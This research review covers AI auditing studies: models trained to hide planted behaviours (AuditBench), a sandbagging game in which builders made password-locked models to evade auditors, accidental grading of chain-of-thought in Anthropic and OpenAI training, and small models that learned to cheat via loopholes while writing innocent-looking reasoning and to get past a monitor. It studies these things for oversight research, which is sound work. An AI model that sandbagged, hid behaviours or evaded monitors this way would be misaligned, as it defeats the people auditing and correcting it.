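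Conversation alone succeeds in a third of investigations even though the models almost never confess, partly because an investigator can see some behaviours directly, such as flattery in every reply. A commenter on the forum version of Sheshadri and colleagues' announcement asked them about this and reported that the training worked on many behaviours but not at all on others, and that having ten guesses makes success fairly easy.

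Scaffolded user sampling, which makes a model write the user's messages, can expose behaviour that the model doesn't confess to. The model that favours Anthropic's staff behaves normally until someone mentions working there, so ordinary questions rarely expose it. With this tool, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then varied the user's employer and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one, both with the weaker training. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

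### White-box tools lost their advantage

How easy a model was to audit depended heavily on its training. Across the four groups of models, the investigator's success rate, averaged over tools, ranged from 22.2% on transcript-trained models with the stronger training to 51.3% on document-trained models with the weaker training.

White-box tools helped only in the easiest group, document-trained models with the weaker training, where they raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On transcript-trained models with the weaker training, they changed the rate by less than a percentage point. Under the stronger training, the investigator did worse with the tools than with conversation alone, by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on transcript-trained ones.

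These are gaps between two rates, and a gap can close because either rate moved. The four groups are the same size, so the rates themselves follow roughly from the default investigator's overall average of 35.5%:

| | Weaker training | Stronger training | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only, all models | about 37% | about 34% | about 3 points |
| White-box tools, all models | about 40% | about 30% | about 10 points |
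| Scaffolded text completion, document-trained models | 86.6% | 82.6% | 4 points |

The training targeted what the models said in conversation, but the tools that use activations lost the most effectiveness. With only 224 default runs in each group, chance could easily move that rate by two or three points, so it is safer to conclude that the white-box tools stopped helping than that they did harm.

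Scaffolded text completion kept most of its success on document-trained models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and still wrote about it when continuing a text. On transcript-trained models, its success rate averaged only about 31%. In the hardest group, no tool beat conversation by more than 2.1 points.

The same commenter had expected white-box tools to do better than other tools, because nobody had trained the models against them, and said the result counted meaningfully against using them for audits. Another commenter replied that the result counts mainly against today's white-box tools, since the class is very broad and researchers have explored little of it.

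### What a tool reveals and what an investigator finds

The investigator's success can drop without a tool's output becoming less informative. Sheshadri and colleagues also ran the tools without the investigator and had a language model judge whether the output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the investigator's results. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

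Investigators often underuse their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it. Investigators with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version of text completion reliably exposed. The scaffolded version helps largely because it writes varied inputs that the investigator would not have written.

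A tool can also distract the investigator from a better approach. With Petri's summaries, the investigator recognised the models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with conversation alone. But it recognised the models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60. With Petri, it questioned the model about a third as often and spent half of those runs testing ideas taken from the summaries. Honesty steering caused a similar problem by making models admit to faults they didn't have.

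The investigator can also misread good evidence. One model hides failure on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes more cheerful as a conversation continues. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

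Sometimes the extra evidence helped a lot. One model is sceptical of AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific laws. On the document-trained version with the weaker training, conversation alone succeeded in 1 of 16 runs, the sparse autoencoder in 8 and the activation oracle in 14. Even here, scaffolded text completion and scaffolded prefilling did slightly better than the oracle, with 15 each.

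Poor use of tools can explain low success in general. It can explain the change between the two strengths of training only if the investigator used white-box tools worse on one set of models than on the other, which could happen if the tools' output became noisier. The tools' settings may also have worked better on models with the weaker training, because Sheshadri and colleagues chose the steering strengths and filtering thresholds using 12 models that had all received it. White-box tools have more such settings than a conversation does, so their performance could drop more on models trained differently.

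### Did evasion of questioning carry over to activations?

AuditBench provides only part of the evidence needed to measure whether training a model not to confess also makes it harder to catch by other means. Every model the investigator audited had received some of this training, so the results only compare more of it with less.

The white-box tools were also less independent of the training than they appear. The activation oracle, the sparse autoencoder and the logit lens all read activations while the model answered a fixed set of 50 questions about itself, such as what it is optimising for that users don't know about. The model had learned to answer questions like these without confessing. If the training changed how the model processes them, the activations on those questions would change most, and activations might still reveal the behaviour on a request that triggers it. Text completion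 avoids questions about the model, which may be part of why it remained effective. If this is right, an audit's resistance to the training depends more on whether it relies on questions about the model itself than on whether it is black-box or white-box. Nobody has tested this on the AuditBench models.

#### Better hidden, or no longer known?

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the two strengths of training against confession without using an investigator. They used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, to examine document-trained AuditBench models at the moment when a prefilled answer pushed them to reveal a secret. The descriptions named the hidden behaviour 32 to 41% of the time after the weaker training, depending on the prompt, but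 only 5 to 6% after the stronger training. The rates were higher still for models with no training against confession.

This makes it hard to attribute the whole decline to the investigator. In the same study, confessions made up about 22% of answers under direct questioning after the weaker training and 0.3% after the stronger. Confessions therefore fell by about 22 points, and the activation readings fell by at least 26. The formula then gives a transfer of about 1.2 or more, although the two measurements used different prompts.

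A transfer above 1 would mean that the training weakened an untargeted audit more than the targeted one. But the formula works only if the behaviour itself stays the same, and here it did not. Prasanna and colleagues found that models with the stronger training showed their planted behaviour much more often on ordinary requests, sometimes incoherently. When they asked the model that opposes AI regulation to name a 2016 film set in a post-apocalyptic wasteland, it suggested a Star Wars film and drifted into remarks about technological governance.

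The stronger training also seems to have changed more than whether the AuditBench models confess. In the first versions, a fault in the training data made many models continue past the end of their answers and invent the user's reply. A scan found this in 20.3% of investigation transcripts, almost always with models that had received the stronger training. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments, so the success rates above come from the corrected versions. Three of the retrained models kept an average of 95.4% of the original Llama's performance on instruction-following tests, but they still sometimes invented facts or wandered off topic. If Prasanna and colleagues used the earlier models, the data fault may explain some of the odd behaviour they saw.

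Prasanna and colleagues consider two explanations for the low activation readings. The stronger training may have made the models more inclined to conceal, or it may have damaged their knowledge of their own behaviour. In the second case, a model would still act on its secret, but it would have little to confess and its activations would contain little for a tool to read. The researchers favour the second explanation but are not confident in it.

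Prasanna and colleagues also trained the original Llama to imitate each AuditBench model's answers to ordinary requests, then questioned the imitators. Imitators of document-trained models with the weaker training against confessing confessed up to 65% of the time, compared with at most 7% for imitators of those with the stronger training. Lost self-knowledge, the explanation the researchers prefer, would account for this difference, because an imitator could pick up the behaviour without learning to describe it. But some imitators of the models with stronger training confessed more at first and then less as training went on. The researchers count this against their explanation, because these imitators could also have been picking up a tendency to conceal.

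The activation readings alone can't settle the question, because one would expect a low reading in either case. Other evidence suggests that much of the knowledge was still there. Scaffolded text completion exposed 82.6% of the behaviours in document-trained models with the stronger training, so those models could still write about PRISM-4's habits. They may have kept the information without applying it to themselves when asked.

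#### Teaching a model to report on itself

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to recover such knowledge with additional training. They planted known behaviours in several hundred copies of a model and trained a single set of extra weights, the adapter, that makes each copy describe its behaviour. An auditor can then attach the adapter to a new model built from the same original and ask that model what it has learned. The auditor needs access to the weights but doesn't have to interpret activations.

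The adapter got at least one correct description from 50 of the 56 AuditBench models. Even if all six failures were among the 28 models that received the stronger training, it worked at least once on the other 22. Counting one correct answer among many as a success is a lenient test, but this result would be hard to explain if the stronger training had erased all trace of the behaviour.

With the adapter, the AuditBench investigator succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. Its lead over black-box tools may be smaller, because scaffolded text completion reaches 58.0% in the corrected AuditBench results.

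Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, improved the way such an adapter learns, by also training it on blends of two models. They tested it on AuditBench models built from Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model, and measured how often answers to 50 questions correctly identified the behaviour. The approximate rates below follow from the gains they report:

| How the behaviour was implanted | Weaker training | Stronger training |
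|---|---|---|
| Documents | 23% | 9% |
| Transcripts | 23% | 24% |

The stronger training made the document-trained models much harder to read but had no visible effect on the transcript-trained ones. This fits the idea that it suppresses or damages self-knowledge, because the document-trained models had much more of it beforehand. Boëlle and colleagues also suggest that these models may be too unlike the ones used to train the adapter. In their Qwen versions, the stronger training also added a larger set of weights, so the two groups differ in more than how strongly they avoid confessing.

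The investigator did worst on transcript-trained Llama models, so the hardest group for it was not the hardest for this adapter. The base model, the tool and the measure of success all changed at once, so we can't tell which caused the difference. Still, the Llama results may not hold for other models. The AuditBench team confirmed that the Qwen models showed their behaviours and rarely confessed, but ran its main comparison of tools only on Llama.

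The planted behaviours are also narrow, and narrow training tends to leave small, readable traces in a model's activations. Behaviours that emerge gradually during ordinary training may be harder for white-box tools to find, so the overall success rates may not fully apply to other models. But narrowness doesn't explain why those tools did worse under the stronger training, since both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

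### Transfer between activation monitors

Two other studies trained models to evade monitors that read activations, so they concern transfer between white-box monitors. *Neural Chameleons* (December 2025) found that the evasion also worked against monitors not seen in training. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (September 2026) found that the evasion mostly failed against other monitor designs, which its authors attribute to their training objective.

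### The missing comparison

Researchers would need two more groups of models to separate the explanations for the AuditBench result. The first would have the planted behaviours but no training against confession, to supply the missing "before" figures. The second would get the same amount of the stronger kind of training, but aimed at something harmless such as tone, to show how much damage the training does regardless of its target.

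They would then compare each tool's raw output as well as the investigator's success. For the white-box tools, they would take readings both when someone asks the model about itself and when an ordinary request triggers the behaviour, using only answers that show the behaviour equally strongly. Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The investigator uses the tools poorly | Its success falls, but the raw output stays as informative as before |
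| The stronger training does general damage | White-box tools do just as badly on the control group |
| The tools read activations on the wrong questions | Readings get worse on questions about the model, but not on requests that trigger the behaviour |
| Evasion has carried over to activations in general | Readings get worse on both, and the control group is unaffected |

More than one of these could be true at once. Even a clear result in the last row would not show whether the model had become better at hiding its behaviour or worse at recognising it. Briefly training the models to describe an unrelated habit would help distinguish the two, because a model that could still recognise its planted behaviour might start reporting that too. Repeating the comparison on a second base model would show whether the result is specific to Llama.

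## Which audits still worked when a team built models to defeat them?

Sheshadri and colleagues trained the AuditBench models to resist one kind of questioning. In the sandbagging game that Taylor and colleagues reported in December 2025, one team built models to get past every audit it expected, and a second team tried to catch those models. Most players worked at the UK AI Security Institute. Some of the model builders came from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and an Anthropic researcher gave advice.

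### The two teams and the five models

The builders, a red team of three or four people, submitted five models and chose the tests. The auditors, a blue team of the same size, had to estimate the probability that each model was sandbagging on each test. The tests covered general reasoning, programming, hard science questions, tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, and a hacking exercise in which the model uses software tools to find hidden text.

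A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test with its password than without it. An innocent model could score no more than 5 points below the model it came from. The game needed the second rule because nobody can reliably verify that a model has lost an ability rather than learned to hide it.

The builders could train their models against black-box detectors but not white-box ones, so no model had been trained against the auditors' probes. The builders could still give a model harmless habits that they expected to set off a probe. Models could have these decoy behaviours whether or not they were sandbagging, so an odd habit was not evidence either way.

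| Model | What it does | Decoy behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Innocent | Overuses double negatives and repeats the options in multiple-choice questions |
| Maple | Innocent | Sometimes switches language while reasoning |
| Yew | Innocent, but padded to look like a larger model | None |
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | None |
| Oak | Sandbags only on the hacking exercise | Same as Baobab |

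When they sandbag, Cedar and Oak imitate a much smaller model, so their wrong answers look like the honest mistakes of a weaker system.

To win, the auditors had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each of the two sandbaggers and at most 50% to each of the three innocent models, with evidence that a referee found clear. They could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model they knew to be innocent, but not with the other four, because the game simulated an audit of a single model.

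In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read outputs, try prompts and run probes. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Nobody told them their results in between. Their overall estimates that each model was sandbagging were:

| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
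| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |

The auditors classified one model of five correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Calling every model innocent would have been right about three. Their one correct call in the first phase, on Oak, was only partly right. They were 75% sure that Oak was sandbagging on the hacking exercise, which it was, but 92% sure that it was sandbagging on the reasoning test, which it wasn't. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their confidence because the rules rewarded doing so.

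### Black-box audits accused the wrong models

After the first phase, the auditors wrote that Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed". Cedar imitated the weaker model so closely that neither people nor automated tools found anything suspicious in its outputs. The innocent models did look suspicious: one automated tool flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions as a possible attempt to look neither weak nor strong.

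The auditors misjudged Yew because they expected a larger model to perform better. Yew was a copy of the small, trusted comparison model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked larger but could only perform the same. The auditors ended the game 95% sure that it was sandbagging.

They also tried many prompts, expecting sandbaggers to improve more than innocent models. But innocent models often improved too, even with prompts that should not have helped them, such as Bible verses and instructions to do badly. Different models also responded to different prompts, so the trusted model was a poor guide to how much improvement was normal. Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew.

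The same methods had done much better in a 40-hour trial game with five simpler models. The auditors caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the innocent models. The sandbagger they caught had learned from instructions to underperform and made obviously deliberate mistakes. The innocent models also lacked the decoy behaviours that caused so much trouble later.

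### The probe was right about Cedar

The auditors trained probes on activations recorded while a model played an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's probe scores were high across many tests, more consistently than any other model's. Relying on the probes would have somewhat improved the auditors' results in the first phase, but they gave the probes little weight because they could not establish what the probes were responding to.

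The auditors had good reasons to doubt the probes. Baobab's double negatives set off its probe, and the auditors noticed this but had no clean way to correct for it. Maple's scores looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not compared with the larger, more varied set that the researchers used after the game. Oak's probe gave results that nobody could interpret. To test it, the auditors told Oak to sandbag, but the score did not rise, so they disregarded the probe. This saved them from a misleading reading but left them without white-box evidence about a model that really was sandbagging.

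Taylor and Bloom, who worked on the study and wrote a commentary on it, still don't know why the probe failed completely on Oak when the same habits only caused false alarms on Baobab. The false alarms show that builders can undermine a held-out detector without training against it. The builders raised an innocent model's scores, which made high scores elsewhere less convincing. A measure of transfer that counts only missed cases would leave out this damage.

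### Training on one correct answer

In the second phase, the auditors chose a test question that a model had struggled with and trained the model repeatedly on one correct solution from a stronger model. They then measured how much the trained model's score on the whole test rose.

Cedar's scores rose sharply, especially on the tests where it had been sandbagging most. The auditors had thought it the safest of the five models, but now they were 96% sure that it was sandbagging. Using the same method, they lowered their estimate for Maple to 49%, just inside the limit.

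The auditors ran out of time before they could train any model on the hacking exercise, or train Yew at all. They trained Oak on other tests and checked whether its hacking score improved. It didn't, probably because Oak doesn't sandbag on those tests, and their estimate of the chance that Oak was sandbagging fell from 93% to 49%. A less direct version of the method had already led them to abandon their only correct answer from the first phase. They also tried training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had restored sandbagging models' hidden abilities in earlier research, but it improved none of these models.

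After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on one correct solution to the hacking exercise, and its score rose by 35 points. They believe this would have persuaded the auditors. But Oak's password raises its score by only 13 points, so about 22 of the 35 points came from something other than removing the sandbagging. The size of the rise after training therefore doesn't measure how much a model was holding back.

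Innocent models also improved, including Baobab, which gained 10 points on the science questions. That is as large as the gap the rules required of a sandbagger, and the auditors kept accusing it. The trusted model gained 10 points on part of the reasoning test. On tic-tac-toe, most models came close to a perfect score, because the opponent always plays the same way and a model can repeat the moves in its example. The auditors also kept the stage of training with the highest score, which would make some improvement appear by chance alone.

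#### Methods that looked better after the game

The Oak result is weaker evidence than the Cedar result because by then everyone knew which models were sandbagging. A researcher who knows the answer can keep adjusting a method until it gives that answer, and can ignore readings that would have misled a real auditor. The 35-point rise is still large enough to be convincing, but the other results from this stage are less clear.

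Probes trained on sandbagging did about as well as the deception probes, detecting Cedar on some tests and missing Oak. The researchers also added random noise to the models' weights to try to disrupt the sandbagging. On tests where a model was sandbagging, its best score with noise averaged about 9% above its normal score, compared with 4% on tests where it was not. An auditor would struggle to tell those two gains apart on a single model. The same technique had roughly doubled scores in models that were simply told to sandbag.

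Sparse autoencoders found features in Cedar and Oak related to errors, hedging and refusal. But in the original Llama model, the most active feature on the tests was about refusing an unethical request, even though the model had not explicitly refused anything. An auditor who didn't know the answer could easily have treated that as evidence of sandbagging.

### Removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it

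A tester who needs to know whether a model can carry out a cyberattack can train a copy on a correct example and record the higher score, without deciding whether the original was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Even if it wasn't and the training simply improved the copy, the tester has still learned something useful about what the model can do. Removing sandbagging fails only if some of the ability stays hidden, whereas detecting it also fails if the tester mistakes an ordinary improvement for sandbagging.

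Taylor and Bloom acknowledge that the game made innocent models hard to tell apart from password-locked ones. A password-locked model does better when the prompt includes its password, but an innocent model may also do better after a change of prompt, because nobody has brought out its full ability. They suggest that the builders could have trained the innocent models to their full ability first. This would have made the game fairer to the auditors but less realistic, since real models can fall well short of their full ability without sandbagging.

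Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers look into training a model on the test itself before measuring its dangerous abilities. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the study, says that detection still matters because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. Training away the sandbagging would restore the test score without revealing this. It also requires training access, which outside testers don't always have, and correct examples, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research.

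#### When most suspects are innocent

In many experiments, half the models misbehave, but an auditor of real systems may see sandbagging or sabotage very rarely. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters. A human researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then sabotaged new versions of them. Twenty-five auditors had 90 minutes per project, with help from AI, and knew that about half the projects were sabotaged. At one threshold, they flagged sabotaged projects 51% of the time and honest ones 31% of the time.

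Now suppose that only 10 projects in 1,000 are sabotaged. At the same rates, the auditors would flag about

10 × 0.51 ≈ 5 sabotaged projects and 990 × 0.31 ≈ 307 honest ones

so fewer than 2% of the flagged projects would be sabotaged. Somebody would have to investigate all 312 to find the five, and would still miss the other five. If that is too much work, people will start to disregard the flags, much as the auditors in the sandbagging game disregarded a probe that was right about Cedar.

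Better auditors would reduce the problem. The human auditors in the same study ranked a sabotaged project as more suspicious than an honest one 59% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74% without being able to run experiments, but the study is too small to be sure it beats people. The automated tools in the sandbagging game date from 2025, so newer ones might find more in the same outputs.

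### Did evasion carry over to the training-based audit?

The game can't show how much learning to evade one audit helped the models evade others, because the builders did not submit versions of Cedar and Oak without the training that made them hard to catch. In a rough comparison with the trial game, reading outputs worked fairly well on that game's simple sandbaggers but failed on Cedar, while training on one correct answer worked in both games. Learning to evade black-box audits therefore does not seem to have protected Cedar from an audit that changes the model. It did not protect Cedar from the probe either.

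Training on correct answers may have worked because it rewards the model directly for using the ability. Unlike reading outputs or probe scores, it doesn't require any sign that the model is holding back.

Training models on a few correct examples was likely to expose sandbagging, because the builders had to use password-locked models and earlier research had already shown that such training unlocks them. Training-based audits could still fail, since Oak's narrow sandbagging defeated the version that trained on other tests. The auditors caught only one sandbagger with this method before they knew the answers. One success can't establish a detection rate, especially since the two games together used ten models and one team of auditors, and both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same Llama model.

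### Would it work on a model that was sandbagging for its own reasons?

Taylor and colleagues warn that underperformance implanted by training may be easier to undo than strategic underperformance. A model that decides for itself when to underperform might also resist being trained to stop. But it might have to reason about the decision, which would give auditors evidence to find in its chain of thought.

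*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) found that models taught to underperform deliberately could resist reinforcement learning meant to restore their ability, but that training on correct examples restored it. This is mildly reassuring, although people had implanted the strategy in these models too. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal et al., 2026) found that a training-based check failed on small models when its examples did not match the condition that triggered the underperformance. It also found that probes wrongly flagged 99% of examples from retrained models that were not deliberately underperforming.

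In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) edited the activations of eleven password-locked models instead of training them. As each model answered questions, they set one component of its activations, at a few layers, to the value it takes when the model answers honestly. This restored 94 to 101% of the lost performance, about as much as training did. The models came from three families, so unlocking such models isn't limited to the Llama model in the game. Adding random noise to the weights of the eleven models failed to unlock any of them.

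A later study by the same researchers, *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026), tried editing a single layer of the model. The edit restored performance in 28 of 33 runs across three kinds of implanted sandbagging, but failed at every layer on a fourth kind. Both studies relied on examples of the same model answering honestly. An auditor who doesn't know whether a model is sandbagging has no such examples, so these methods are closer to removing sandbagging than to detecting it.

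Probes may have performed poorly partly because of how researchers build these models. Cedar and Oak learned to imitate a weaker model, so they may have no internal representation of underperforming, and a lie detector would then have little to detect. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

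The team then trained 13 models whose written reasoning showed that they knew what they were hiding. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities still did badly, with typical accuracy between 50 and 65%, where 50% is guessing. The same detectors reached 81 to 85% on models that were only told to lie. So probes' trouble with trained deception can't be explained entirely by models not knowing what they are hiding.

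The introspection adapter that Shenoy and colleagues tested on AuditBench gave a modest signal on Cedar and Oak. With the adapter attached, the two models described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that do not sandbag. The adapter never identified what either model was doing, and Shenoy and colleagues had included sandbagging models in its training after finding that this improved results on these two. It also can't be attached to Baobab, Maple or Yew, which came from other models, so the 15.8% is weak evidence of how often it would have wrongly flagged the innocent models that misled the auditors.

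## Can concealment arise in ordinary training without anyone intending it?

In the experiments described so far, researchers deliberately trained against a detector or planted a secret. A developer can also train against a detector by mistake, usually by scoring the model's chain of thought. Many developers try to leave the chain of thought unscored so that a monitor can still use it to learn what the model is planning. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their training had scored some of it anyway.

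### Graders that could read the reasoning

In reinforcement learning, the reward often comes from a grader, a language model that reads and scores the model's output. If the software passes the grader the model's reasoning along with its answer, the grader may lower the score because of something in the reasoning. The grader then acts as a detector for whatever it penalises, although nobody set it up as one, and training favours reasoning that it scores highly.

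Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes covered computer use through a graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. Anthropic also reported that the same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but gave no percentage for either. Some later accounts apply the 8% to all three models.

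Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, revised the figures. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary that quotes them, describes them as lower bounds:

| Model | Episodes that exposed reasoning to the reward |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

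The August figures count only episodes that Anthropic later trained on, which may be why the Mythos Preview figure fell. The longer list is more worrying. Anthropic acknowledged that it had found more leaks after believing that almost all of them were closed.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes two earlier incidents besides the one Anthropic disclosed in April. Claude Opus 4's reasoning could be scored during training, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this. A separate error exposed the reasoning in a very small number of Opus 4.6's episodes to scoring, mostly near the end of training.

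Redwood Research argues that a person reading 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the April error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones are all clean is about 0.02% (0.92^100). But the separate Opus 4.6 error affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it.

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had received reasoning text during some of the training of several released GPT-5 models. It had built a system to detect this kind of mistake automatically and found these cases by running it over past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (complete attempts at a task). OpenAI investigated and found no clear loss of monitorability, which is how well a monitor can identify what a model is doing.

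### Why OpenAI thought the damage was small

OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with outside researchers, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026) assesses OpenAI's two main lines of evidence.

First, OpenAI compared the scores that graders gave with and without access to the reasoning, and they barely differed. If a grader gives an answer the same score either way, training puts little pressure on the reasoning to change. The comparison can't detect very small effects, however, because rewording a language model grader's instructions can also change its scores. Redwood Research suggests that two graders without access might plausibly disagree 3% of the time for this reason alone, which would make an effect on 1% of scores too small to detect.

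The second line of evidence is a score from the suite of monitorability tests that OpenAI introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability*. The score stayed fairly steady through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant as a comparison and found the score unaffected, but it did not run this comparison for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI backed this up with experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning. Nearly all of them exposed more samples to grading than the training of any released model had. The properties of the reasoning that OpenAI tracked, such as how confident it sounded, did not change much.

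Redwood's reviewer, who mostly agreed with OpenAI, wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had caused. Before the investigation, the exposure could quite possibly have done large and obvious damage, which both checks would probably have detected.

### How a rare disclosure could disappear

The remaining concern is about reasoning that matters a great deal but hardly ever occurs. Redwood's example is a model that has power-seeking goals and mentions them in 0.1% of its chains of thought. The affected grader marks those trajectories down and is otherwise indifferent to the reasoning. With GPT-5.4 Thinking's figures, the share of all trajectories that receive this penalty is

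0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 15 in a million. If the model mentions its goals equally often everywhere, another 985 mentions per million trajectories go unpenalised. But as long as nothing rewards those mentions either, the only consistent pressure on them is downwards, and the model may eventually stop making them.

Neither of OpenAI's checks would detect this. The grader's scores would change on one in 1,000 of the trajectories it graded, far fewer than would probably change if its instructions were reworded. The monitorability score averages results from tests of many other things. Even if those tests prompted such mentions at the same 0.1% rate, losing all of them could lower a detection rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

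It is much less clear whether so little pressure could have this effect. The reviewer argues that it might, because the training run is so large that a tiny fraction of it could still exceed the training in most published experiments. But the review gives the product above as 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high, so this part of the argument is weaker than it looks. As a rough guide, the reviewer supposes that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). Fifteen in a million of that is 150 million tokens, which is still a lot of text. OpenAI knows the real total but treats it as commercially sensitive.

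The reviewer puts the chance that the exposure suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or something as alarming at perhaps 3%. Even then, the model would probably reveal a harmful action in its reasoning, because it would need to plan the action there. Developers would mainly lose early evidence that the model had bad goals. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that they thought the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. They may well know that no such mentions occurred, since people and automated tools check training transcripts for oddities, and one alarming remark per 1,000 would be hard to miss.

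How reassuring this is therefore depends on how much one trusts OpenAI. The reviewer writes that the case would not be convincing at all if the company had reported only the evidence that favoured it.

### Less informative reasoning with no detector at all

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) found in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that reasoning can become less useful to a monitor even when the reward depends only on the answer. This can therefore happen without the more obvious cause, a grader that reads the reasoning.

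Their measure is the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, given the prompt. It expresses how much the reasoning helps to predict what the model will produce, beyond what the prompt already reveals. To estimate it, they have the model write 16 chains of thought for the same prompt, each followed by an output, and compute for each output

information = log (probability of the output after its own reasoning ÷ average probability of it after each of the 16)

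Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning but 0.1 on average across the group of 16 reasoning samples. The ratio is 8, and its natural logarithm, the information estimate, is about 2.1. If the reasoning is so generic that all 16 samples make the output equally likely, the ratio is 1 and the estimate is zero. With 16 samples, the estimate can't exceed log 16, or about 2.8. When the estimate is used as a reward, it is also divided by the length of the output.

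Anwar and colleagues prove that even a perfect monitor gains nothing from reading the reasoning if the reasoning carries no information about the output. They also prove that such information is not sufficient for monitoring. For example, the reasoning may reveal which method a program will use without revealing whether the program cheats. For a particular property such as cheating, they show that reading the reasoning can raise a perfect monitor's accuracy by at most the square root of twice the information the reasoning carries about that property. If that information is 0.005, the gain is at most 10 percentage points.

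They trained small Qwen models with 7 billion parameters on three tasks, each with a deliberate loophole:

- On hard mathematics problems, the checker accepted the correct answer or any negative number.
- In a translation task, the model had to restate mathematical claims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. It earned the reward if the result compiled, even if it was an empty statement.
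- On short programming problems, the reward depended on two tests that the model could see, while a third stayed hidden.

Another 7-billion-parameter Qwen model served as the monitor, reading the prompt and the reasoning to judge whether the model being trained was cheating. In one set of runs the monitor's verdict had no effect on the reward, yet on the mathematics and Lean tasks the reasoning came to carry less information and the monitor became much less accurate. The models wrote what looked like a sincere attempt, with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an output that used the loophole.

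When Anwar and colleagues added the monitor's verdict to the reward, both measures fell further on all three tasks. On the programming problems, the model cheated less for about the first 400 steps, then learned to get past the monitor and went back to cheating.

#### Did the models hide anything?

The results under task reward alone are easy to overinterpret. If a model has learned to answer −1 to every question, its reasoning carries no information about the answer, however frank it is, because anyone can predict the answer from the prompt.

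Monitor accuracy has a similar problem, since it depends on how often the model cheats. A monitor that catches 60% of cheats and clears 95% of honest answers is right about 92% of the time when 10% of answers are cheats. When 90% are cheats, it is right only about 64% of the time, even though it is just as good at recognising each kind of answer. Some of the fall in accuracy could therefore come from the model cheating more often.

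The transcripts are better evidence of concealment, because they show innocent-looking reasoning followed by a cheat. But they also have a simpler explanation. Writing a negative number takes no reasoning, so the model can keep producing the kind of reasoning it learned earlier while training changes only the last line. The reasoning then no longer affects the answer, and it misleads a monitor that reads it even though nothing rewarded the model for misleading the monitor.

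These alternatives are less plausible for the runs that rewarded the model for satisfying the monitor, where the model seems to have learned something about the monitor. Cheating rose more slowly in those runs, yet the monitor's accuracy and the information in the reasoning both fell further.

#### Rewarding informative reasoning

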